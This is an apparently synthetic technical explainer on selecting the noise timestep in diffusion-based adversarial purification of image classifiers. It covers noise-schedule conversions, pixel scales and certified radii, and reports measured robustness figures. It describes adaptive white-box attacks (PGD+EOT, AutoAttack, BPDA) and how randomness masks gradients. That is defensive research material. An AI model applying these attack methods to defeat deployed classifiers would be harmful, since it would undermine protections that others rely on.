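# Choosing the Diffusion Timestep in Adversarial Purification

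## What the timestep controls and how to convert it into a noise level

Adversarial purification defends image classifiers against deliberately altered inputs. A generative model cleans each image, and an ordinary classifier, not retrained for the purpose, then labels it. When the generative model is a diffusion model, the defence adds Gaussian noise to the image and the model removes it, which is meant to remove the attacker's alteration too. The diffusion timestep, t*, sets how much noise the defence adds. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method as DiffPure.

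### Attacks, budgets and accuracy

An adversarial example is an image x + δ, where x is an ordinary picture and δ is a perturbation that makes a classifier give the wrong label but is too small to change what a person sees. Undefended classifiers have almost no resistance to such examples. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, Nie and colleagues found that a standard set of attacks reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to zero.

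The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ. An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to any single colour value, usually at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (8 brightness levels out of 255) and 4/255 on ImageNet. An ℓ2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, usually at 0.5 on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who spreads an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 evenly can change each one by only about 2.3 levels. The attacker can also concentrate the perturbation on a few pixels and change those much more.

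Two numbers describe how well a purifier works. Standard accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the purifier and classifier together label correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share on attacked images, and it is meaningful only for a specified attack and perturbation budget. Nie and colleagues measured standard accuracy on whole test sets but robust accuracy on a fixed random sample of 512 images, because attacking a purifier takes a lot of computation. At an accuracy near 70%, the standard error for 512 images is about two percentage points. Comparing two timesteps on the same images reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but a one-point gap is still weak evidence that one timestep is better.

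Most evaluations assume an adaptive white-box attacker, who knows the whole defence, purifier included, and designs the attack against it. The literature on purification relies mainly on these attacks:

- PGD+EOT (projected gradient descent with expectation over transformation) repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that raises the classifier's loss and pulls it back inside the budget after each nudge. The purifier's random noise makes every gradient different, so the attack averages over several runs, commonly 20.
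- AutoAttack is a ready-made package of four attacks, with a separate two-attack version for randomised defences. Nie and colleagues ran both versions and reported whichever gave the lower accuracy.
- BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) runs the real purifier forwards but replaces its gradient with that of a simple stand-in, which helps when the true gradient is unavailable or too costly.

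Lee and Kim (2023) showed in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that early robustness figures came from attacks that were too weak.

### One purification, step by step

Suppose the defence receives an attacked image x + δ. Every diffusion model comes with a forward process that runs from t = 0, the image as it is, to t = 1, practically pure noise. Along the way it shrinks the image a little at a time and adds Gaussian noise. Many small Gaussian steps add up to one large one, so the defence can jump straight to t* with a single random draw:

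x(t*) = √α(t*) · (x + δ) + √(1 − α(t*)) · z

Here z is standard Gaussian noise, drawn independently for every colour value, and α(t*) is a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. The image's colour values are multiplied by the square root of α(t*).

The reverse process then works back from t* to 0 in small steps. At each step, a neural network uses the current image and t to estimate the score, the direction in which images become more probable at that noise level. The solver moves the image in that direction, undoes a little of the shrinking and adds a little fresh noise. Nie and colleagues used a fixed step of 0.001, so a timestep of 0.1 takes 100 steps. The classifier receives the image at t = 0. Both processes are random, so two purifications of the same image give slightly different outputs.

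Dividing the forward equation by √α makes it easier to see what happens to the perturbation:

x(t*) / √α = x + δ + σ · z, where σ = √((1 − α) / α)

The forward process shrinks the image and the perturbation δ by the same factor, so δ stays the same size relative to the image. The added noise masks δ, but removing it depends on the reverse process rebuilding the image without it. The equation also shows that the noise level σ is the right unit for choosing t*, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the factor that shrinks the image. Two diffusion models at the same σ receive the same noisy image up to a change of scale, whatever their timesteps are.

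t* must be large enough for the noise to cover the perturbation, or the reverse process will restore it with the rest of the image. If t* is too large, the noise also covers the features that determine the label, and the reverse process may generate a clean image of a different class. *NADD* (2026) proposes a purification framework meant to ease this trade-off but still lists t* as a key hyper-parameter.

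### From timestep to noise level

A timestep is a position in a noise schedule, the rule that fixes how fast the forward process adds noise. The most common schedule comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It has 1,000 steps, and the variance β of the noise added at each step rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02, for images whose pixels run from −1 to 1. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) gives the continuous version, in which noise enters at the rate β(t) = 0.1 + 19.9t. Integrating that rate from 0 to t yields the exponent in α:

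α(t) = exp(−(0.1t + 9.95t²))

σ(t) = √((1 − α(t)) / α(t)) = √(exp(0.1t + 9.95t²) − 1)

With 1,000 steps the discrete and continuous versions agree almost exactly, so "t* = 0.1" and "100 steps" describe the same setting. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) lists the same expression for σ and uses it as a common scale for comparing several families of diffusion model.

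The formula covers both main benchmarks. DiffPure uses a model with this schedule on CIFAR-10, and its ImageNet model belongs to a family by Dhariwal and Nichol. According to *SDEdit* (2021), which edits images with the same noise-and-denoise procedure, that family has the same two constants, 0.1 and 20.

The table converts the timesteps that Nie and colleagues used on the two benchmarks (0.075 to 0.15), and two larger timesteps, into noise levels. The last column uses the cosine schedule instead for the same timesteps.

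| t* | Steps of 1,000 | α (linear) | σ, linear, pixels on [−1, 1] | σ, linear, pixels on [0, 1] | σ, cosine, pixels on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 75 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.125 | 125 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.15 | 150 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 0.40 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

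On the linear schedule, the noise level σ is roughly 3.4 times t* for t* up to about 0.15. Above that, σ grows faster, and doubling t* from 0.15 to 0.3 multiplies it by 2.4. A search over evenly spaced timesteps therefore takes larger steps in noise level at its upper end.

Lee and Kim's results provide an independent check of the formula. They varied the number of forward steps from 30 to 300 on this schedule and reported a total noise variance, 1 − α, of 0.012 at 30 steps and 0.606 at 300. The formula gives 0.012 and 0.604, and the small difference at 300 steps is about what one extra step would add.

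Going the other way, from a wanted noise level to a timestep, means solving a quadratic equation:

t* = (−0.1 + √(0.01 + 39.8 · ln(1 + σ²))) / 19.9

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) had to convert a noise level into a timestep. They used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. Smoothing starts from a chosen σ, so they looked for the timestep at which (1 − α)/α equals σ². They point out that α always falls as t grows, so a simple numerical search finds this timestep even if the schedule has no closed-form inverse. In practice, you can compute σ for every α value stored with the model and take the step with the nearest σ.

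#### Pixel scales

Diffusion models with the linear schedule usually take pixels on [−1, 1], whereas attack budgets and most classifier code assume [0, 1]. The [−1, 1] range is twice as wide, so the same noise has half the σ on [0, 1], and a budget of 8/255 on [0, 1] becomes 16/255 on [−1, 1]. At t* = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels out of 255, while the attack budget is 8 levels. The ratio of noise to budget is therefore near 5, but dividing the [−1, 1] noise level by the [0, 1] budget gives a ratio near 11.

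Randomized smoothing commonly uses noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 for pixels on [0, 1]. A level of 0.25 on that scale is 0.5 on the diffusion model's scale, which corresponds to t* ≈ 0.145. Using 0.25 in the formula without converting it gives t* ≈ 0.073, which adds half the intended noise.

#### Linear and cosine schedules

Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, introduced the cosine schedule because the linear one destroys small images too early. In the last quarter of the linear schedule their samples were almost pure noise, and a model trained on it lost little image quality when they skipped up to a fifth of the reverse process. Their replacement is

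α(t) = f(t) / f(0), with f(t) = cos²( (t + 0.008) / 1.008 · π/2 )

where t is again a fraction of the whole process. The signal now fades at a steady rate through the middle and barely changes at the two ends. *Generative Models* (2026), a recent textbook-style treatment, sets the two schedules side by side and gives the same account of the difference.

In purification, a timestep copied from a linear-schedule paper into a cosine-schedule model adds about half the intended noise. The linear schedule reaches a σ of 0.34 at t* = 0.1, while the cosine schedule needs t* ≈ 0.2. This mistake is easy to make on CIFAR-10 because both kinds of model are in use. Nie and colleagues used a linear-schedule model, and Carlini and colleagues used a cosine-schedule model from Nichol and Dhariwal.

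At small timesteps, using the cosine schedule instead of the linear one roughly halves σ, and so does measuring it on [0, 1] instead of [−1, 1]. The table's last two columns show that the two reductions are almost the same size, so one mistake can hide the other. For example, at t* = 0.1, σ is 0.17 for a cosine model on [−1, 1] and also 0.17 for a linear model on [0, 1]. A practitioner who checks the first value against the second without noticing the different pixel scales will think the noise level is correct, although the image has received half the noise it should have.

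Giving the timestep as a step count is riskier than giving it as a fraction, because the noise at a given step depends on the total number of steps. Nichol and Dhariwal also lengthened the process from 1,000 to 4,000 steps, so step 100 of their cosine schedule is t = 0.025, where σ is only 0.05, about a seventh of the noise at step 100 of the usual linear schedule. On CIFAR-10, this is about 6 brightness levels, less than the 8 that the attacker may add to every colour value.

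Even when the timestep is expressed as a fraction, the same value can give different noise levels in different model families. In the "variance exploding" family, which adds noise without shrinking the image, σ grows exponentially with t. With the constants that *SDEdit* lists for its bedroom images, t = 0.1 gives a σ of 0.029 for pixels on [0, 1], whereas the linear schedule gives 0.17. Karras and colleagues recommend models in which σ equals t, so t = 0.1 gives a noise level of 0.1.

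Papers use α for two different quantities. Nie and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues write α for the cumulative quantity in the equations above. Ho and colleagues write α for the factor belonging to a single step and ᾱ for the running product. Later purification papers use either convention; *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), which sets t* separately for each image, uses ᾱ. Putting the single-step value at step 100 into the conversion formula by mistake gives σ ≈ 0.05 instead of 0.34.

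### The time cost of a larger timestep

A larger t* also takes longer, because the reverse process has further to go. With a fixed step of 0.001, the solver calls the network 50 times at t* = 0.05 and 150 times at 0.15. Nie and colleagues timed a single image on one NVIDIA V100, a data-centre graphics processor:

| t* | CIFAR-10, seconds | ImageNet, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| no purification | 0.055 | 0.062 |
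| 0.05 | 5.12 | 5.58 |
| 0.1 | 10.56 | 11.13 |
| 0.15 | 15.36 | 17.14 |

Each step takes about a tenth of a second, and the total time grows in proportion to t*. At t* = 0.1, the defended CIFAR-10 classifier is 190 times slower than the undefended one, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out real-time use. A smaller step size would make purification even slower with little benefit, since robust accuracy hardly changed when they reduced the step size to 0.0001.

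Testing takes far more computation than purifying each image once, because a PGD+EOT attack with 200 iterations and 20 noise draws per iteration runs the purifier 4,000 times on every image. At t* = 0.1 with the full 100 steps, that is 400,000 network calls per image, not counting the gradients. Sweeping several timesteps repeats this computation for each one, which partly explains the samples of 512 images.

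Whether running time grows with t* depends on the solver, though, and the defender can use one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Lee and Kim used five denoising steps at every setting from 30 to 300 forward steps, so their running time stayed flat as the noise increased. Carlini and colleagues used a single step, in which the network estimates the clean image directly from the noisy one. Their denoiser and classifier together processed 825 CIFAR-10 images a second on a newer A100 processor, in batches of 1,000. Hardware and batching explain part of the difference from DiffPure's ten seconds an image, but most of it comes from making one network call instead of DiffPure's hundred.

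Using fewer denoising steps affects how well the defence works as well as how fast it runs. In Lee and Kim's tests, more denoising steps on the defender's side could raise robust accuracy, and the gain was larger for a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step than for a deterministic one. Carlini and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers were more accurate on images denoised in one shot than on images denoised through the full sequence. These findings are compatible because Lee and Kim measured accuracy under a gradient attack, while Carlini and colleagues measured it under random noise. A t* tuned with 100 reverse steps may not be best for a purifier that takes five, so papers should report the step count along with the timestep, schedule and pixel scale.

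## Estimating the least noise that hides a perturbation

The case for adding noise starts from the idea that enough noise hides the attacker's perturbation. *NADD* still describes the forward process as eliminating adversarial perturbations. If this is right, the lower limit on t* is the first timestep at which the noise hides the perturbation.

### DiffPure's theorem

Nie and colleagues argued for such a timestep by comparing two populations of images. Let p be the distribution of clean images and q the distribution of attacked ones, and let p_t and q_t be the same distributions after the forward process has run to t. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(p_t ‖ q_t) measures how strongly images from p_t tend to give away that they did not come from q_t. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Theorem 3.1 of the DiffPure paper is

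∂D(p_t ‖ q_t) / ∂t ≤ 0

with equality only when p_t = q_t. Adding noise therefore never makes the clean and attacked populations easier to tell apart. Nie and colleagues concluded that the noise washes the perturbations out, and that some smallest t* brings the divergence below a chosen threshold.

The theorem gives no usable rate. Its proof does contain an exact expression for the speed of the fall:

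∂D(p_t ‖ q_t) / ∂t = −½ · β(t) · F(p_t ‖ q_t)

Here β(t) is the rate at which noise enters, and F is the Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the scores of the two distributions. Nobody can write down F for real photographs under a real attack, so the formula can't be used to choose a timestep. The theorem also doesn't require a large decrease in divergence, so a fall from 1,000 to 999 by t* = 0.1 would satisfy it.

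The theorem also concerns whole populations, while a defence has to get individual images right. Suppose an attacker with an unlimited budget swapped every cat picture in a balanced collection with a dog picture from the same collection. The population would be unchanged, so the divergence would be zero without any noise, but the classifier would give the wrong answer for every cat and dog. A small budget rules out this swap, but the theorem doesn't take the budget, labels or classifier into account.

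Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2024) proved the same result for discrete-time diffusion models in *LoRID*. They split the divergence at step t into the divergence at step t + 1 and a term that cannot be negative, so the divergence never increases from one step to the next. They note that this holds only for distributions, and they separately derive an upper bound on the distance between a single purified image and its clean original. That bound includes the full length of the perturbation at every timestep, so it also does not identify a timestep at which the perturbation is gone.

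Two later papers question how much the theorem explains in practice. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, argue that the noised clean and noised attacked distributions still differ noticeably at timesteps practical for purification. They therefore train the reverse process to start from noised attacked images. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the distance between sets of images with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard score for image generators. Purification brought the attacked set closer to the clean set, but a smaller distance did not consistently go with higher robust accuracy across several purifiers and timesteps.

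### How far apart two noised copies remain

For a single image, the calculation is exact. Take a clean image x and its attacked version x + δ, and noise both to the same t*. After division by √α, the first is a Gaussian centred at x and the second a Gaussian centred at x + δ, and both have standard deviation σ in every colour value. They differ only along the line that joins their centres. Measured in standard deviations, the distance between the centres is

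d = ‖δ‖ / σ

and the KL divergence is d²/2, or ‖δ‖² / (2σ²).

The separation d determines how well anyone could tell the copies apart. Suppose an observer who knows x and δ sees one noised image and has to guess whether it came from x or x + δ. The best possible guess is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. That is 69% at d = 1 and 98% at d = 4. At d = 10, the observer makes about three mistakes in ten million guesses. A separation of one standard deviation is a reasonable, if arbitrary, criterion for calling the perturbation hidden.

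On CIFAR-10, an attacker who changes all 3,072 colour values by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 8/255 × √3072 = 1.74 on the [0, 1] scale. At t* = 0.1, σ is about 0.17, so the noised clean and adversarial images are about 10 standard deviations apart and the KL divergence is about 52.

In any one colour value, noise of 43 brightness levels swamps a change of 8, and the separation is only 0.18 standard deviations. But the observer can combine the evidence from all 3,072 values. Because the noise in each value is independent, the separation grows with the square root of the number of values, a factor of 55.

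Reducing the separation to one standard deviation requires σ = 1.74, which the linear schedule reaches near t* = 0.50. The noise's standard deviation is then 1.7 times the full brightness range. For an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the same criterion gives t* ≈ 0.26. Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 for the first budget and 0.075 for the second.

Real attacks do not always use the whole budget. Liu and Wei measured the perturbations that PGD produced within the 8/255 limit and found an average length of about 1.08. The table gives the separation for that length and for the two full budgets.

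| t* | d, full ℓ∞ budget (length 1.74) | d, measured PGD (length 1.08) | d, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 13.6 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

On ImageNet the mismatch is larger. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 colour values, so a budget of only 4/255 allows a perturbation of length up to 6.1. At t* = 0.15, the setting Nie and colleagues used, the noised copies of the clean and perturbed images are about 23 standard deviations apart. Reducing that gap to one standard deviation would require t* ≈ 0.70.

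These numbers give a sufficient condition for noise alone to protect against δ, but not a necessary one. When d is small, δ cannot much affect any purifier or classifier, because it changes the probability of any particular output by at most 2Φ(d/2) − 1. At d = 1 this bound is already 38 percentage points, so the criterion is not strict. When d is large, δ may or may not change the purifier's output, depending on the network, because the purifier receives only the noisy image and not x or δ separately.

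### Matching the timestep to a certified radius

Randomized smoothing turns the same ratio into a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for Gaussian noise. Suppose a classifier gives the right label to noisy copies of an image with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then no perturbation shorter than

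R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority vote. The proof considers the most fragile classifier that still labels noisy copies of x correctly with probability p. On noisy copies of x + δ, that classifier is right with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d), which stays above one half as long as d is smaller than Φ⁻¹(p). A classifier that is more consistent under noise can therefore withstand a larger separation, and d need not be as low as 1.

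For example, σ = 0.25 on the [0, 1] scale corresponds to t* ≈ 0.145 on the linear schedule. If 99% of the noised and denoised copies get the right label, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 and R = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, so the vote withstands every perturbation within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If only 90% of the copies get the right label, the radius drops to 0.32, which no longer covers that budget. On the [−1, 1] scale, the radius of 0.58 becomes 1.16.

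Carlini and colleagues applied this method with 100,000 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the vote is correct and the radius is at least the stated length. The table shows their ImageNet results in per cent, with the matching timestep on the linear schedule for each noise level.

| σ on [0, 1] | t* | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
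|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.145 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros come from the limited number of votes. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, we can conclude only that p is at least about 0.9993, at the usual confidence of 99.9%. Φ⁻¹(0.9993) is 3.2, so the radius cannot exceed 3.2σ, which is 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 for the three rows. The radius a defender wants therefore sets a minimum σ, and with it a minimum timestep. Noise beyond that minimum only lowers accuracy in this table, where the smallest σ that can reach each column's radius has the highest score.

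On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and σ = 0.25, Carlini and colleagues certified 63.0% of images using an off-the-shelf classifier and 65.5% after fine-tuning it on denoised images. Certification is a guarantee against every perturbation within that radius. Nie and colleagues reported 78.58% robust accuracy for the same radius at about half the noise level, but they measured it against one package of attacks.

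The ImageNet score of 71.1% was a record in 2022, 14 points above the previous best, and Cohen and colleagues had reached 49% in 2019. Others have since improved on the method:

- *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) outperforms classical smoothing at a fraction of the cost of the diffusion-based methods.
- Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, raised both certified and standard accuracy on ImageNet by adapting the denoising to each input.
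- *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the denoiser's mistakes. At a radius of 1.25 on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, this raised certified accuracy from 89.8% to 92.0%.

None of this gives a useful guarantee for DiffPure's main setting. To cover a full ℓ∞ perturbation at t* = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p) would have to exceed 10.2, which means the classifier could be wrong on fewer than one noisy copy in 10²⁴. That error rate is too low to confirm with any feasible number of votes.

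DiffPure also purifies the image once and classifies the result, without taking a vote. The worst-case formula still applies to a single draw if the attacker cannot see the noise. If the purifier and classifier get an image right 99% of the time at t* = 0.1, an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 could in the worst case reduce that to 27%, and a full ℓ∞ perturbation could reduce it to practically zero.

### What protects the classifier at small timesteps

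DiffPure nevertheless kept much of its accuracy under attack at t* = 0.1, so something besides the covering effect of the noise must contribute. Tests by Nie and colleagues suggest that the reverse process does. They kept the timestep and the forward noise the same and changed only the reverse process. The usual version, which adds fresh noise at every step, had a robust accuracy of 70.64% against AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 39.86% for a deterministic version, which adds none. On unattacked images, the deterministic version was slightly more accurate, at 90.79% compared with 89.02%.

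Both versions had the same σ and therefore the same separation d, so the forward noise cannot explain the 31-point gap. Nie and colleagues suggested that the deterministic version is easier to attack because it contains much less randomness.

Those figures come from a weaker attack than the one Li and colleagues later used. Their attack was PGD+EOT with 200 iterations, 20 noise draws per iteration and full gradients through the purifier. They also used 100 forward steps and measured 45.83% for the random reverse process and 41.21% for a deterministic one. Most of the 31-point gap therefore arose because the first attack was weak against a random purifier. The remaining gap of under five points still exceeds the run-to-run variation of about one point.

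The deterministic version still has random forward noise, so comparing the two does not show what happens without any randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) tested this directly by giving the attacker the noise values the purifier would use. The attack targeted a random purifier on CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

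| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Forward noise only | 45.41% |
| Reverse noise only | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Noise that the attacker knows does not hide a perturbation, because it shifts the clean and attacked images by the same amount. The 16.80% is therefore what the purifier achieves by removing perturbations itself. The other 30 points depend on the attacker not knowing the noise. Revealing only the forward noise lowered the random purifier's result by just two points, but it removed almost all the robustness of a purifier with a deterministic reverse process, which had no other randomness.

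An attacker who doesn't know the noise is at a disadvantage because the most damaging direction differs from draw to draw. Liu and Wei computed the best perturbation of the same image for two different draws and found an average correlation of only 0.08. An attacker who averages gradients over many draws does a little better, but the resulting perturbation still has a correlation of only 0.17 with the best one for the draw the defence uses. Liu and colleagues also built a perturbation against 128 known draws at once, and it raised the classifier's loss much less than one built against a single known draw.

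The two groups disagree about whether this counts as robustness. Liu and Wei call it gradient masking, which means that the defence makes useful gradients hard to find without removing the weakness. They consider accuracy genuine only if it remains when the noise is fixed and known, and in their CIFAR-10 tests that accuracy was 23.7%. Liu and colleagues treat randomness as a separate source of robustness that a defender can deliberately strengthen.

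The right figure depends on the attacker. If the defence draws fresh noise after the image arrives, an attacker who cannot predict that noise cannot tailor the image to it, so the relevant measure is accuracy averaged over draws. An attacker who can predict the random number generator faces the weaker defence. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. An image that fools the purifier on one draw in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten submissions.

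### How much of the perturbation the purifier removes

Fixing the noise also lets researchers measure how much of a perturbation the purifier removes at each timestep. Liu and Wei purified an image and a slightly perturbed copy with the same noise, then divided the distance between the two outputs by the distance between the two inputs. They call this ratio the compression rate. A rate of 0.23 means 23% of the perturbation's length remains.

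The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results. Robust accuracy is measured against an attacker who knows all the noise and has an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The last column gives results for a purifier that skips the forward noise and runs only the random reverse process.

| t* | Compression rate, random | Robust accuracy, random | Robust accuracy, deterministic | Robust accuracy, reverse process only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
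| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.02 | 0.42 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 8.6% | 2.2% | 18.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 23.7% | 10.9% | 34.9% |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 35.3% | 15.6% | 43.0% |

Random purification moves attacked images further from their clean originals rather than restoring them, increasing the average distance from 1.08 to 3.64. But when the clean image is purified with the same noise, it moves too, and the two outputs land close together. Liu and Wei found that, with fixed noise, robust accuracy plotted against compression rate falls on a single smooth curve for all three kinds of purifier. The curve's shape depends on how large a perturbation the classifier can withstand without purification, so a defender with a different classifier needs a new curve.

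The compression rate takes much less compute to measure than robust accuracy, because it needs no gradients and no attack. A defender can compute it on a few images at each candidate timestep. But the rate is measured with random perturbations, and Liu and Wei found that purification largely preserves changes that turn one natural-looking image into another. A perturbation of that kind will shrink less than a random one.

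The last column shows that robust accuracy was higher at every timestep without forward noise, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this noise washes the perturbation out. In these tests, the reverse process removed the perturbation, and a larger t* helped by making that process run for longer. Robust accuracy rose gradually with t*, with no timestep at which the perturbation suddenly disappeared, and was still rising at t* = 0.15.

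## Measuring how much noise the label survives

The upper limit on t* comes from the need to preserve the label, not from the need to remove the perturbation. After too much noise, the reverse process may return a convincing image of the wrong class. *NADD* calls this outcome "purification error" and counters it with a correction that pulls the output back towards the input. The error can occur without an attack, so a defender can measure it on clean images.

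### How the reverse process reaches the wrong class

Imagine that every image is a single number. Images of one class are all +1, images of the other are all −1, and the two classes are equally common. The defence adds noise of standard deviation σ to a +1, which gives y = 1 + σz. By Bayes' rule, the probability that y came from +1 is

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−2y/σ²))

A perfect random reverse process draws from the clean images that could have produced y, so it returns +1 with probability q and −1 with probability 1 − q. If the original is +1, σ = 1 and the noise draw is z = −0.9, then y is 0.1 and q is 0.55, so the process returns −1 in 45% of runs. Each −1 is a clean example of the other class, with no sign that the original was +1.

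A deterministic reverse process sends every positive y to +1 and every negative y to −1. The table gives the chance of ending at the wrong peak, averaged over all noise draws, with σ taken from the linear schedule.

| t* | σ | Wrong peak, random reverse process | Wrong peak, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.25% | 0.16% |
| 0.15 | 0.52 | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 12% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 29% | 21% |
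| 0.5 | 3.41 | 46% | 38% |

Doubling t* from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the random version's error rate from one image in 400 to one in eight. The deterministic version makes fewer errors throughout, which fits Nie and colleagues' finding that it is slightly more accurate on unattacked images. *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem* (2026) describes both versions as ways of dividing up the space of noised images. The random version gives each noised image some probability of reaching each class, while the deterministic version places it in exactly one class's region.

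For real images, the error depends on how far, in units of σ, the original lies from plausible images of other classes. The two peaks in the example are 5.9 standard deviations apart at t* = 0.1. A photograph of a truck differs from any photograph of a dog in thousands of colour values, so trucks and dogs should stay distinguishable under much more noise than two breeds of dog.

### Why DiffPure's error bound cannot set the timestep

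Nie and colleagues addressed the upper limit with a second theorem, which bounds the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean original x. Theorem 3.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s

Here ε_a is the attacker's perturbation, and δ is now the probability that the bound fails. The quantity γ is half the noise rate β integrated from 0 to t*, which makes √(e^(2γ) − 1) equal to the noise level σ. C_s is twice the largest length that the estimated score may have, and Nie and colleagues leave it as an unspecified constant. The remaining constant depends on the number of colour values, n:

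C_δ = √(2n + 4√(n · ln(1/δ)) + 4 ln(1/δ))

In the proof, the first term is the full length of the perturbation. The middle term covers the noise from the forward process and the fresh noise from the reverse process, which are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ each. The last term covers the movement due to the score network.

On CIFAR-10, n is 3,072, and with δ = 0.05 the constant C_δ is about 81. At t* = 0.1 the middle term alone is about 27.5, while an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 3.5 on the same [−1, 1] scale. The bound is this loose because the proof counts the network's movement as error on top of the noise, even though that movement removes the noise.

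The bound is also smallest at t* = 0, where the last two terms vanish and the defence does nothing. Nie and colleagues infer that t* should be small, and they expect the best value to balance this against the need to remove the perturbation. But the bound includes the full length of the perturbation at every timestep, so no term falls as t* rises, and the bound can't be used to find that balance. Zollicoffer and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error that grows with the timestep even for an ideal denoiser. That bound doesn't involve the label either, and a purified image can keep its class even when it lies farther from the original than one that loses it.

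### What changes when a diffusion model rebuilds a photograph

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) measured the loss of the label directly in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, although they were studying the structure of images, not adversarial attacks. In their forward-backward experiment, they added noise to ImageNet photographs up to a chosen t, ran the reverse process back to zero and compared the results with the originals. Their diffusion model, like the one DiffPure uses on ImageNet, worked at 256×256 pixels and was trained without class labels.

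To find out which features had changed, they ran each original image and its rebuilt version through a ConvNeXt classifier and computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations at each layer. The early layers respond to small local features, and the final outputs encode the class. They used 10,000 images, ten from each class, and took the most common similarity value at each timestep.

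The similarity of the early layers began to fall at small t and declined smoothly. The similarity of the final outputs stayed high for longer, then dropped sharply near t = 0.5. Around that drop, the order reversed and the early layers became the most similar. ResNet classifiers of several widths and depths showed the same pattern.

Small features of the original can therefore survive in an image of a new class. A leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and at another timestep a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another example, a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights. Ho and colleagues had reported that large amounts of noise preserve only large-scale features, but Sclocchi and colleagues disagree. For a defender, a visible resemblance between the purified image and the original is thus poor evidence that the label has survived.

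If the model follows the linear schedule, as DiffPure's does, t = 0.5 corresponds to a σ of 3.4, more than six times the noise at DiffPure's ImageNet setting of t = 0.15. The defender still can't safely go up to t = 0.5, because the similarity curve follows the most common outcome and many images change class earlier. In Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results, accuracy without an attack had already fallen to 60% at t* ≈ 0.40.

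#### Why the class changes abruptly

Sclocchi and colleagues explain the sudden drop with a simplified model of images as trees. A class label generates a few large parts, each part generates smaller parts, and so on down to the lowest-level features. Noise blurs these features, and an ideal observer infers the class from them by working up the tree.

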